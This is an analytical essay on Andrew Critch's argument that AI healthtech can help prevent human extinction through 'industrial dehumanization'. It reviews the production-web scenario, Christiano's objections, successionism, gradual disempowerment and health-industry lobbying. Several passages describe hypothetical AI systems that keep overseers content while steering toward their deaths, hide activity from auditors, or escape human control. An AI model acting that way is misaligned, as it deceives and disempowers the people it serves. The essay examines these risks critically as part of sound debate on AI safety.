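# Andrew Critch's case for AI healthcare work as a way to reduce extinction risk

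## The post and the earlier work it builds on

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked on the risks of advanced AI since 2012, argues that people could keep control of the first very capable AI systems and still die out some years later. Firms would keep automating until the industries that build and maintain machines could supply one another and no longer needed people as workers or customers. Critch wants to resist this by strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, and he has chosen to work in healthcare himself. He posted his argument, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, on 12 October 2024 to the Effective Altruism Forum and to LessWrong, a discussion site that carries much of the writing on AI risk.

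Critch mainly addresses members of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. A "theory of change" describes the steps by which a piece of work should lead to a larger result. Critch uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can perform all aspects of human labour on request. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system act according to someone's values, whether those of a single user, a company or humanity as a whole. Loss of control is an event after which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Most research on extinction from AI has dealt with loss of control, usually of one powerful system. Critch writes about multipolar risk, the danger that arises when many AI systems, firms and states interact and nobody is in charge.

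### From the control problem to a company

Critch started with the control problem. From 2012 he tried to build and fund a community of people who took it seriously, and in 2015 and 2016 he did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studied the mathematics of AI safety. Around that time he concluded that multipolar risks, which involve many systems, would attract even less work than the danger from a single system, because they are harder to turn into a definite, solvable problem. A researcher can test whether one program obeys one user, but it is much less clear what to test in a market of ten thousand programs that all obey their users.

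Critch's first approach was open-source game theory, which studies programs that can read each other's code before they act. Such a program may be able to prove that its opponent will cooperate, and then cooperate in turn, whereas ordinary players have to guess what the other side will do. He moved on to video-game environments that included caretaking relationships, and then to healthcare.

Critch says it took him most of the years from 2012 to 2021 to see that he should be building for-profit businesses. When a company grows by helping its customers, the help brings in money that pays for more help, and he thinks such feedback loops can change industries on a global scale. In 2024 he was running a company of this kind and reserving 1 to 1.5 working days a week for the control problem. He defends this split by arguing that loss of control has become more imminent since 2012 but also much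 less neglected, and that he has been fairly good at anticipating technology over the past ten years. He lists no past forecasts that readers could check, so they have to take his foresight largely on trust. His earlier papers do show that he was writing about an economy without people well before the healthtech post.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) already outlined the idea, listing the economic displacement of humans among the social conditions that could lead to an AI catastrophe. It also coined the term "prepotent" for AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop even if everyone agreed to try. Such AI need not be cleverer than people at everything. It is dangerous because humans tolerate only a narrow range of air, water, temperature and food, while machines can work under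 the sea or on Mars. Most large, unstoppable changes to the planet would therefore eventually kill people. Critch uses the same reasoning in the healthtech post when he names pollution and resource depletion as likely causes of death. Critch and Krueger set aside the case of an extinction that people could prevent at every point but never do, which by 2024 had become central to Critch's argument.

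### The production web

The healthtech post rests on the "production web," a story Critch (2021) told in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the story, software firms sell a "management assistant" that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff, so they automate most of their own jobs. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, which pushes others to adopt it.

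The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they form a small economy by trading with one another. It includes firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with "precision manufacturing" firms whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Together these firms need no input from outside the group. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

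Up to this point most people are better off, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But nobody can see what the companies are doing. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies and leave no paper trail for auditors to use. Antitrust law doesn't help, because it is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies have less and less reason to supply people at all, and they gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

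Critch told several versions of the story. In one, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. A fast version, in which software organizations trade in a new digital currency, takes a couple of years. Humans die out in all of them. Critch calls what the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker wanders off, the group keeps going and the walker catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people take the lead along the way without changing the destination. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept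 and comments as tkgilbert, explained that roles and market structure account for such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do.

In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process on course by weeding out any slow producer. Critch therefore described two approaches. One is to try to give every AI system and company a strong preference against human extinction, and the other is to reduce the pressure itself and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He thought both were worth doing and arguably necessary, and warned that aligning or shutting down individual systems would not be enough. His later plan to strengthen particular industries is also an attempt to change the structure around AI systems.

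The 2021 post also has a diagram of the industries in the web. Critch reprinted it in 2024 and presented those industries as the minimal set that could eliminate people from the economy as both producers and consumers. Eliminating people as consumers matters more to the argument, because automation alone removes them only as workers, and firms would still have to please them as customers. But if mines sell to factories, factories sell robots to builders and power companies, and those sell buildings and electricity back to the mines, then every firm has customers without selling to people.

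Critch gives no data or model to show that this set of industries could sustain itself. That would depend heavily on the precision manufacturers, whose robots would have to make everything the other firms need, including computer chips. The diagram is best read as a sketch of how an economy could supply all its own inputs, and it doesn't show how close any real economy is to doing so.

### Paul Christiano's objections

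Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he could not see why any of these companies would maximize production if its AI did what the shareholders wanted. He argued that a company with an aligned AI would also automate, join the same network of trades and produce just as efficiently. It would pass the proceeds to its owners, and if food and oxygen were running short, it would work to secure them. Christiano therefore read the story as one of ordinary alignment failure inside individual companies.

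Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He described a board that holds regular check-ins with its automated chief executive. The check-ins keep the system close to what the board wants, but they also slow the company down, so the board cuts them back to keep up with rivals. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. Christiano was not persuaded. He thought that a system that keeps its board members content from day to day while understanding that its actions will lead to their deaths is a central example of what alignment research exists to prevent.

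They also disagreed about how much of an edge a company gains by neglecting people. Christiano thought the edge was tiny, because supporting people would cost so little that competition could not squeeze them out in any relevant span of time. He estimated that if the average saver reinvests 99% of income and someone who cares about human welfare reinvests only 95%, the second person's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. The loss may be even smaller. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, the second person's fortune grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and their share falls by less than a third.

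Critch accepted that the long-run cost is tiny but held that the early advantage is not. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that puts efficiency first grows inside one of them, too quietly for leaders to notice and negotiate a halt. That culture pulls ahead, and its rival lets a similar subculture develop to keep pace. Christiano asked for a concrete mechanism. He questioned why American and Chinese manufacturers of some product would cooperate with each other better than the United States and China do, when a firm that gave its know-how to foreign rivals would lose out. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less where both gained, and said he would try to clear up the confusions in a later post.

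Christiano makes the stronger case in this part of the exchange, because the story depends on production-minded firms in rival countries working together unusually well, and Critch never fully explains why they would. Critch does suggest a different answer when he writes that members of the subculture do not share the aim of preserving humanity, "but their tech is aligned with them." He develops this idea in his 2024 argument, where he places much of the blame on people who would accept humanity's replacement and whose machines obey them.

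Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that governments would do nothing. He argued that a handful of powers could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn those powers' leaders that they too were about to die. Critch replied that he saw at least a 10% chance this century that competing cultures gradually give up control of their technology until people die out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single system takes over the world. His 2024 figures are much higher.

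### Sorting risks by who is responsible

Two years later, Critch returned to the production web in *TASRA* (2023), a paper he wrote with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They classified the ways AI could harm a whole society according to who is accountable, using a series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order so that every possible case falls into a category.

| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no |
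|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
| Are they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization (if yes: 6. State weaponization) |

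The production web is their main example of diffused responsibility. They also cite a real case, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies together wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. The healthtech argument fits this type, but it also draws on willful indifference, which covers people who pursue profit or influence and let the harm happen. The sorting method handles this combination badly because it classifies any case where no single group is accountable as Type 1 before reaching the questions about intent. It therefore wouldn't distinguish thousands of unconnected people who are each content to see humanity replaced from thousands who had no idea.

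Critch and Russell also changed the companies' goal in the story from simply maximizing production to a blend of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the companies' software has learned by imitating human business leaders. This change bears on Christiano's first question. It makes the companies' aims easier to believe, though it still amounts to saying that the software learned the wrong goal. The paper proposes public remedies, including regulation of algorithms on the model of food and drugs, and institutions that monitor the worldwide behaviour of algorithms for self-contained production webs. Critch and Russell point to oil and tobacco as industries that people built and then found very hard to regulate because the companies interfered with the regulators. In 2024 Critch proposed using the same kind of influence on humanity's behalf.

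The last step came four months before the healthtech post, when Critch (2024) told AI researchers in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no technical field helps humanity regardless of who uses the results, and that alignment is no exception. An AI system that obeys its user will also obey a user who wants help building something unsafe. Methods for making AI do what people want also let companies ship products sooner, which tends to speed up the whole field. Researchers therefore need a model of how businesses and governments will apply their work. Critch gives the warm response from some readers as one reason for setting out his views on industry that October. In the healthtech post, he applies the point to the whole economy, arguing that once AI systems are obedient enough to do any job on request, what happens to people depends on what their owners and customers ask the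 systems to do.

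## How the economy could stop serving people

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance of arriving before the end of 2029. No AI could do every kind of human work by the end of 2025, but that is only slight evidence against a 20% forecast. He put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at 15% and split the other 85% between two routes to extinction.

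Critch gave a 35% chance to the first route, in which people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems. He put 28 of those 35 points on extinction becoming certain before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. He gave a 50% chance to the second route, industrial dehumanization, which is his name for the gradual removal of people from the economy. People keep control of the first AGI systems but later cede the Earth to machines bit by bit, until pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three kill them. He put 40 of those 50 points on extinction becoming certain between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. When he quoted this passage in a comment under the post, the figure was 44 points instead of 40. The quotation seems to come from an earlier version, since 80% of 50 is 40.

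### What the numbers imply

The two percentages don't overlap, because Critch counts the second route only in futures where loss of control has not already doomed everyone. By his estimates, people survive the first route in 65 futures out of 100, but die out by the second in 50 of those 65, or about 77%.

| Change to Critch's figures | Extinction by loss of control | Extinction by industrial dehumanization | Survival |
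|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Halve the first risk, keep the 77% rate | 17.5% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Remove the first risk, keep the 77% rate | 0% | 77% | 23% |
| Halve the 50 points for the second risk | 35% | 25% | 40% |

This helps explain Critch's priorities. If he is right, even a complete solution to loss of control would leave humanity with less than a one-in-four chance of survival. But the calculation assumes that the second risk would stay at 77% if the first fell. It might fall too, because governments that had learned to restrain the first AGI systems might also be better at managing the economy that followed. The table also leaves out how hard it would be to halve either risk.

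Critch's inputs are personal judgements. He says his AGI dates come from years of AI research and more than a decade of private forecasting practice, which he doesn't think a blog post can convey. He gives no calculation for the 35% or the 50%, and he doesn't explain why the second figure is so far above the "at least 10%" he gave for a similar process in 2021. Most AI researchers are much less pessimistic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, even though the question covered a broader set of outcomes than his 85%.

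Critch thinks regulation could best reduce the first risk by allowing a broad range of AI applications while rigidly prohibiting fully automated AI research. In such research, AI systems would build better AI systems without people and could improve too fast for anyone to control. One commenter doubted that a ban could hold for ten years, because cheaper hardware and better algorithms would make this research possible in small data centres and eventually on home computers.

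As of early December 2026, the United States has no such ban. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, though none is law. One would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a milder rule that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

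### The machine economy and the human economy

Critch focuses mostly on the second risk. He divides industry into a machine economy, which creates and maintains machines, and a human economy, which serves people and not machines. Mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight belong to the machine economy. Healthcare, agriculture, education, entertainment and environmental stewardship belong to the human economy. The division depends on who uses the product, so a hospital run entirely by AI would still be part of the human economy as long as it treated people.

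Healthcare depends on other industries more than they depend on it. A hospital needs electricity, buildings and deliveries, but a power company needs hospitals only because its engineers fall ill and many of its customers are households. If AGI does the engineers' work and factories buy the power, as in the production web scenario, the company can do without engineers and households, and therefore without hospitals. Critch expects the machine economy to flourish after AGI while the human economy languishes, and he thinks the healthcare industry could disappear in the 2030s.

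### Successionism

Critch thinks some people would let the economy stop serving people because they would be fine with it. He calls their attitude successionism, which means expecting machines to replace humanity within our lifetimes and accepting it. Expecting AI to become a new species is not enough to make someone a successionist.

Critch lists six attitudes that can lead to such an economy. Egoists and tribalists care more about their own goals, or their group's, than about humanity, and he compares them to tobacco companies. Shortsighted people pursue a near-term goal and ignore its later effects, like oil executives who do nothing about global warming. Misanthropes think humanity deserves punishment for what it has done to the environment, other species or past cultures. Some transhumanists, who want to use technology to take life beyond its human form, would sacrifice humanity to do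 it. Some people in romantic relationships with AI might find it beautiful for themselves, or everyone, to die for an artificial loved one. Other people see AI systems as humanity's children and our replacement as a normal change of generations.

The first two attitudes fit the definition poorly. A tobacco executive doesn't foresee and accept the death of everyone, and most selfish or shortsighted people would be horrified to learn that their business was leading to it. If these two attitudes count, successionism is very common, but good evidence would easily change people's minds. The other four attitudes are harder to argue people out of and probably much rarer.

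Critch expects 1 to 10% of people to willfully tolerate the dehumanization of the economy and gain power from it, until they too are dead and machines have replaced them. They could work together without sharing or explaining their motives. One developer might despise humanity, while another thinks of AI as a child. Obedient AI would not stop them, because it would obey them too. Research on obedience therefore addresses much of the first risk but little of the second.

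Critch does not explain how so small a group would gain so much power. Successionists might reinvest more of their income in machines than other people do. Suppose they start with 5% of the world's wealth and reinvest everything they earn, while everyone else reinvests half, and all wealth earns the same return. They would own half of all wealth once the total had grown about 36-fold. For that to happen within a decade, the total would have to grow by about 43% a year. If everyone else reinvested 90%, the successionists' own fortune would have to grow about six trillion-fold before they owned half. Through reinvestment alone, a small minority would take over in Critch's time frame only if growth were extraordinary and most other people reinvested a far smaller share of their income.

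### How many successionists there are

The 1 to 10% figure comes from Critch's conversations. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. Many told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. He applies the same range to people in general, which would mean roughly 80 million to 800 million successionists. The AI developers Critch knows are a poor guide to the rest of humanity, and some of them may have been trying out a provocative idea.

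No survey appears to ask AI researchers whether they would accept human extinction. The closest ones measure how likely researchers think it is or how much it worries them. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, and the subject wasn't among their top ten concerns. But researchers who aren't worried about extinction may simply not expect it, so this result doesn't show whether they would accept it.

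Later writing confirms that successionists exist and that some of them have influence. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reported on a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who called them "cheerful apocalyptics." In the extract reprinted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price says their position is niche but has influential believers, and he cites an account of Google co-founder Larry Page arguing passionately that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. A few people like Page could matter more than millions of successionists without money or machines, so the number of successionists may be the wrong thing to measure. The share of people who hold the view could also grow. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people find the risks of AI painful to think about, and that ideologies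 which present our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve that pain.

Critch's range is a reasonable guess about his own professional circle. For humanity as a whole it has almost no support.

### Whether there would be time, and who would object

RobertM, a commenter on LessWrong, questioned whether extinction would come through a slow economic decline. In most of his scenarios for losing control of AI within a decade, the technology is so advanced, and attack so much easier than defence, that extinction wouldn't require such a decline. Even if people kept control of their AI systems, he expected someone to kill everyone quickly with such technology, on purpose or by accident.

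Critch replied that if people lose control and die, he counts that under the 35%, even if they die because machines push them out of the economy. The extra 50% covers only futures with no loss of control. He agreed that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the most likely cause, but his forecast runs to 2050.

This clarifies how Critch divides the probabilities, but it doesn't fully answer RobertM's point. Critch's second route includes armed conflict, so it can cover a war that grows out of the automated economy. But a terrorist who engineers a plague with the help of an obedient AI fits neither route, and Critch's 35, 50 and 15 percent already add up to 100, leaving no probability for that case. If RobertM is right about how easy attacks will be, some of the 50 points should go to attacks like this, and a stronger healthcare industry would protect against them mainly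 by treating the sick.

Another commenter pointed out that the people who hold most economic and political power would strongly oppose human extinction. They don't agree that they are heading for it, or on which policies would prevent it. AI could help them agree on both, and a gradual decline would leave plenty of time for that. Critch's account suggests part of an answer, since successionists can cover for one another and the majority loses power as the economy shifts. But the majority starts with nearly all the power, and he doesn't explain why it would fail to act before losing that power.

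### Decline without successionists

Three months after Critch's post, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a similar decline that could happen without anyone accepting extinction. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

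In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives firms a reason to supply those things. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and most people's spending power falls unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. As in the production web, firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind their competitors. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which speeds up the change before AI is ready to do those jobs.

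Governments may not protect people from this, because they too would need people less. A state that taxes AI companies and relies on automated police and soldiers has less to fear from its citizens. If it also pays everyone's income, it gains leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to the public.

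*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison and argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better evidence that people can lose political influence and still live comfortably.

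Kulveit and colleagues allow for that outcome. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Markets stop supplying food and other goods that take a lot of resources, even if entertainment stays cheap. Critch's post leaves out these steps between an automated economy and people's deaths. Kulveit and colleagues are also more cautious than Critch. They say that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, and they give no dates.

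### Who owns the machines

Both accounts face an objection about demand. Mines, factories and power companies can sell to one another indefinitely, but their owners presumably want something in return. If those owners are people, the whole machine economy may exist to satisfy human wants, however few workers it employs.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that wealth and power will become concentrated in very few hands. Most people might lose all influence, while the owners of capital would keep theirs. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If they do earn wages, cheap copying may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax whatever is left. Competition doesn't force owners to give up ownership, since they can let an AI make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the profits.

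The objection is stronger against Kulveit and colleagues than against Critch. Critch can explain where the demand would come from, because his successionists are owners who would let the machine economy grow whether or not it served anyone. But they would have to own enough of the economy to outweigh everyone else, so his argument still depends on the weakly supported 1 to 10% figure.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered the ownership objection in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He pointed to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution but missed out on most of the new wealth. If people nominally owned a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's but didn't understand or run it, they might find that nobody respected their property rights.

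Duvenaud expects the danger to come late. For a long time, people might live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. Eventually land or energy would become scarce, and others would start to see it as "criminally decadent" to spend an acre and its sunshine on a few people when the same resources could support millions of virtual beings. He thinks there is a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, but he admits that people might go on collecting a small rent forever.

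*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which people and AI systems each accumulate their own physical capital. The human share of the economy shrinks towards zero because the AI part grows so much faster, though inequality among people may fall. The human population need not die out as its share shrinks, but only if the AI systems respect human property. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates these two outcomes and adds that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

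Critch's forecast has no separate category for a future in which people survive without influence, so that outcome falls within his 15% for survival. Much of the disagreement is over how much of his 50% for extinction should move to that outcome. The arguments about ownership suggest that a good deal of it should. Duvenaud's squeeze on land and energy could still kill people, but he places it after a long and fairly comfortable period, which is hard to fit into Critch's 2030 to 2050 timeline.

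### Whether people would resist

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also raises Carl Shulman's objection that honest AI advisers would warn the few leaders able to stop the decline. Those leaders deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. The essay's guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

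It then tries to describe the most plausible version of the decline. About twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that are slightly misaligned but give their users an advantage. People who profit from these systems adopt beliefs that justify using them, including indifference to the long term, support for AI rights, and successionism. In this scenario, successionism is as much a result of competition as a cause of it. If successionism does spread this way, Critch could be wrong about how many people hold the view today and still be right that it will matter later.

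Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual decline include the feedback that speeds the decline but omit the feedback that would slow it, such as people organizing when technology threatens them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers bargained over AI in 2023. Jedlička expects conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced, with different results in the United States, the European Union and China. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

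The early examples are mixed evidence, because looms and threshing machines spread despite the protests. Those protesters also had labour to withhold, which people in Critch's future would not. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with automated surveillance and security forces might stop unrest before it grew. Resistance would therefore work best early, while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička's criticism also applies to Critch's forecast, in which the successionists act and the other 90 to 99% of humanity mostly do not.

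## How industries that serve people are meant to protect them

Regulatory capture usually means that an interest group, such as an oil company, has gained a hold over the rules that govern it. Critch wants humanity to gain that kind of hold relative to machines. Industries that serve people would do much of the lobbying, because they lose their customers if people die. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch says these industries have about five years to secure enough of the gains from AI for humanity to keep pace with machines. He hopes that countries will agree to give such industries permanent priority and to prevent the extreme competition that AGI would otherwise cause.

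### The steps of the plan

The plan needs five things to happen. Critch doesn't set them out in order, and he argues for some much more fully than others.

| Step | What Critch offers in support |
|---|---|
| Businesses that serve people grow with the help of AI | An argument: good products pay for themselves, and current AI models can already do a great deal of good |
| They gain money and a stake in keeping people alive | He states that they have the stake and assumes that they can secure the money |
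| They lobby for rules that keep people involved in industry | One sentence, which says that successful businesses have a "natural motivation" to do so |
| Their products lead people to value human life | An analogy with ChatGPT and a suspicion that the indirect effects could be massive |
| Humanity keeps enough power to bargain | He assumes it, on the grounds that people cannot survive without it |

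His case is best for business growth and thinnest for bargaining power, which decides whether anyone survives.

Critch considers three approaches helpful and perhaps necessary. Social movements could help people enjoy their lives and take joy in seeing others flourish. Governments could require human involvement in industry, for example by making somebody accountable for what a company does. Businesses could strengthen the human economy. Critch focuses on business because he thinks it is more neglected and potentially more powerful than the other two. A successful company can also advance those by lobbying for laws and supporting social events.

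Critch excludes companies that grow by hurting people, and gives illegal arms dealers and social media companies as examples. The second example is awkward for his plan because social media companies belong to the human economy, since they entertain people and sell nothing that a mine or a power plant needs. They depend on living users, yet Critch thinks they do harm. A company whose business depends on people being alive therefore may not care much about their welfare.

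### What ChatGPT's release shows

Critch thinks a product can change minds faster than an argument. He says the release of "ChatGPT-4" (OpenAI's chatbot running GPT-4) did far more to make policymakers aware of AGI than all the earlier reports and arguments combined. One reason he gives is that most people find direct experience more convincing than logic or data. Another is that a popular product creates common knowledge, meaning that people know something, know that others know it, and can coordinate on that basis. An official who privately worries about AI can raise the subject more easily once everyone in the room has used the chatbot.

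He is probably right that ChatGPT got people's attention. Joel Richard, who chairs the technology practice at the lobbying firm Invariant, told Bloomberg Government that "the ChatGPT moment was real for a lot of folks." But Richard also described companies from every sector coming to Washington for market advantages and government contracts. Many of the people who started taking AI seriously responded by trying to profit from it.

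The analogy with healthcare is weaker. People who tried ChatGPT learned about AI by using it, whereas a patient who gets a correct diagnosis from an AI tool learns that AI is good at medicine. The patient may also feel glad to be alive and more attached to other people, as Critch hopes, or may become more willing to trust machines. Critch cites no evidence that better healthcare makes anyone less willing to see humanity replaced.

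Critch also argues that the more good people do with current AI, the less they will feel a desperate need for superintelligence to solve their problems. Some people object that this "feeds" the AI industry by advertising its benefits. Critch thinks they draw too harsh a boundary between humanity and AI. Both effects are plausible, since a cure from current AI would leave the patient with less need for future AI but also give investors more reason to fund it. ChatGPT is better evidence for the second effect, because its success drew money and competitors into the field.

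### Whether business is neglected

Critch says effective altruists focus so much on government and technical work that they neglect business. This is partly why he had little to do with the movement for about six years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he volunteers, now gives grants to for-profit companies without taking a share in them, and he would like it to find more good ideas to support.

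One commenter suggested that business is not neglected, because so many people outside the movement already work on it. Healthcare is an extreme case, since Americans spent $5.3 trillion on health in 2024, or 18.0% of GDP, according to the *NHE Fact Sheet* from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. Another start-up adds almost nothing to an industry of that size.

Critch could answer that few founders build health companies in order to keep people in the economy. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that successful businesses will naturally be motivated to lobby for people. If ordinary commercial motives are enough, the existing health industry should already be protecting people. But if protection depends on founders with Critch's motives, his companies would be a tiny part of the industry and would have to resist investors who wanted something else.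 His best reply may be that established health companies will adopt AI too slowly to secure their share of the gains, so new companies have to do it, but he doesn't make that argument in the post.

### What the health industry lobbies for

The United States already has a large health industry, and companies there must disclose their federal lobbying, so it offers a way to check whether such an industry would defend people. *Patterns of Federal Lobbying by the Hospital Industry* (Korostoff-Larsson, Shore and Taylor, 2026) puts the health sector's total lobbying spending at $751 million in 2024, including $388 million from drug and health product companies and $133 million from hospitals and nursing homes. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

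But AI companies are only a small part of what Critch calls the machine economy, which, like the human economy, has a strong lobby today. Utilities spent $132 million on lobbying in 2024, about as much as hospitals and nursing homes, and Bloomberg Government's *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil* (2025) put them on track for $150 million in 2025. Electronics companies were the second-biggest spenders in the second quarter of 2025. Drug and health product companies outspent them by 38%, according to The Fulcrum's *Pharma Industry and Ballard Partners Dominate the Lobbying Space*.

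Hospitals defend patients most reliably when patients bring in money. In 2025 they fought limits on provider taxes, which states charge hospitals to help fund Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. These taxes also bring in federal money, because the federal government matches what a state spends on Medicaid. By fighting the limits, hospitals were protecting both their own income and poor people's insurance. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026) shows the same overlap in one organization's lobbying early that year, listing hospital reimbursement and payments to outpatient departments alongside help with insurance premiums.

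On prices, drug companies' interests diverge from patients'. PhRMA, the companies' main trade group, spent more than $12.2 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *PhRMA Lobbying Remains Near Record High, PBMs Drop* (2026) noted that the group strongly opposes tying American drug prices to lower prices abroad. *Lobbying Expenditures and Campaign Contributions by the Pharmaceutical and Health Product Industry*, which covers 1999 to 2018, describes four state measures to contain drug costs, three in California and one in Ohio. The industry gave money to the campaigns against them, and all four failed. Drug companies reply that high prices pay for research that future patients need.

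KNSI Radio reported that lobbying disclosures don't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill, or how much it spent on each issue. But the disputes over Medicaid and drug prices suggest that the industry mainly defends its own income, and helps patients when doing so also protects that income.

That might be enough for Critch, whose plan requires hospitals only to want living customers, not to be generous. But hospitals also need those customers, or someone else, to pay the bills. Some hospital owners could also do without patients altogether. Korostoff-Larsson and colleagues list Apollo Global Management, a private equity firm, among the biggest hospital lobbyists because it owns two large health companies. If power plants became a much better investment than hospitals, a firm like that could sell its hospitals and buy power plants.

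Lobbying can also fail. Axios (2025) reported that most of the health industry's efforts to shape that year's big Republican tax and spending law failed, leaving hospitals and insurers to face millions more uninsured people and caps on provider taxes, though Congress did set aside $50 billion over five years for rural health. The industry makes up 18% of the economy and was lobbying a government that still needs people's votes and taxes. In Critch's scenario, its successors would have to succeed when people have much less power.

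### Reserving work for people

One commenter proposed a more direct way to keep people involved. The law already reserves certain tasks for qualified doctors, lawyers, accountants and auditors. Governments could extend this system by requiring credentials that machines cannot hold. The commenter expected this to slow economic growth somewhat and called the idea good but far from perfect.

Illinois has tried something similar with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. The act forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapy with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to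 $10,000.

The law shows that a government can reserve work for people even when software could do some of it. It also shows that two of Critch's approaches can conflict. A company could not offer cheap automated therapy in Illinois, however much it helped customers. AI health companies grow faster without such laws, so many would have a commercial reason to lobby against human involvement, whereas Critch expects successful businesses to lobby for it.

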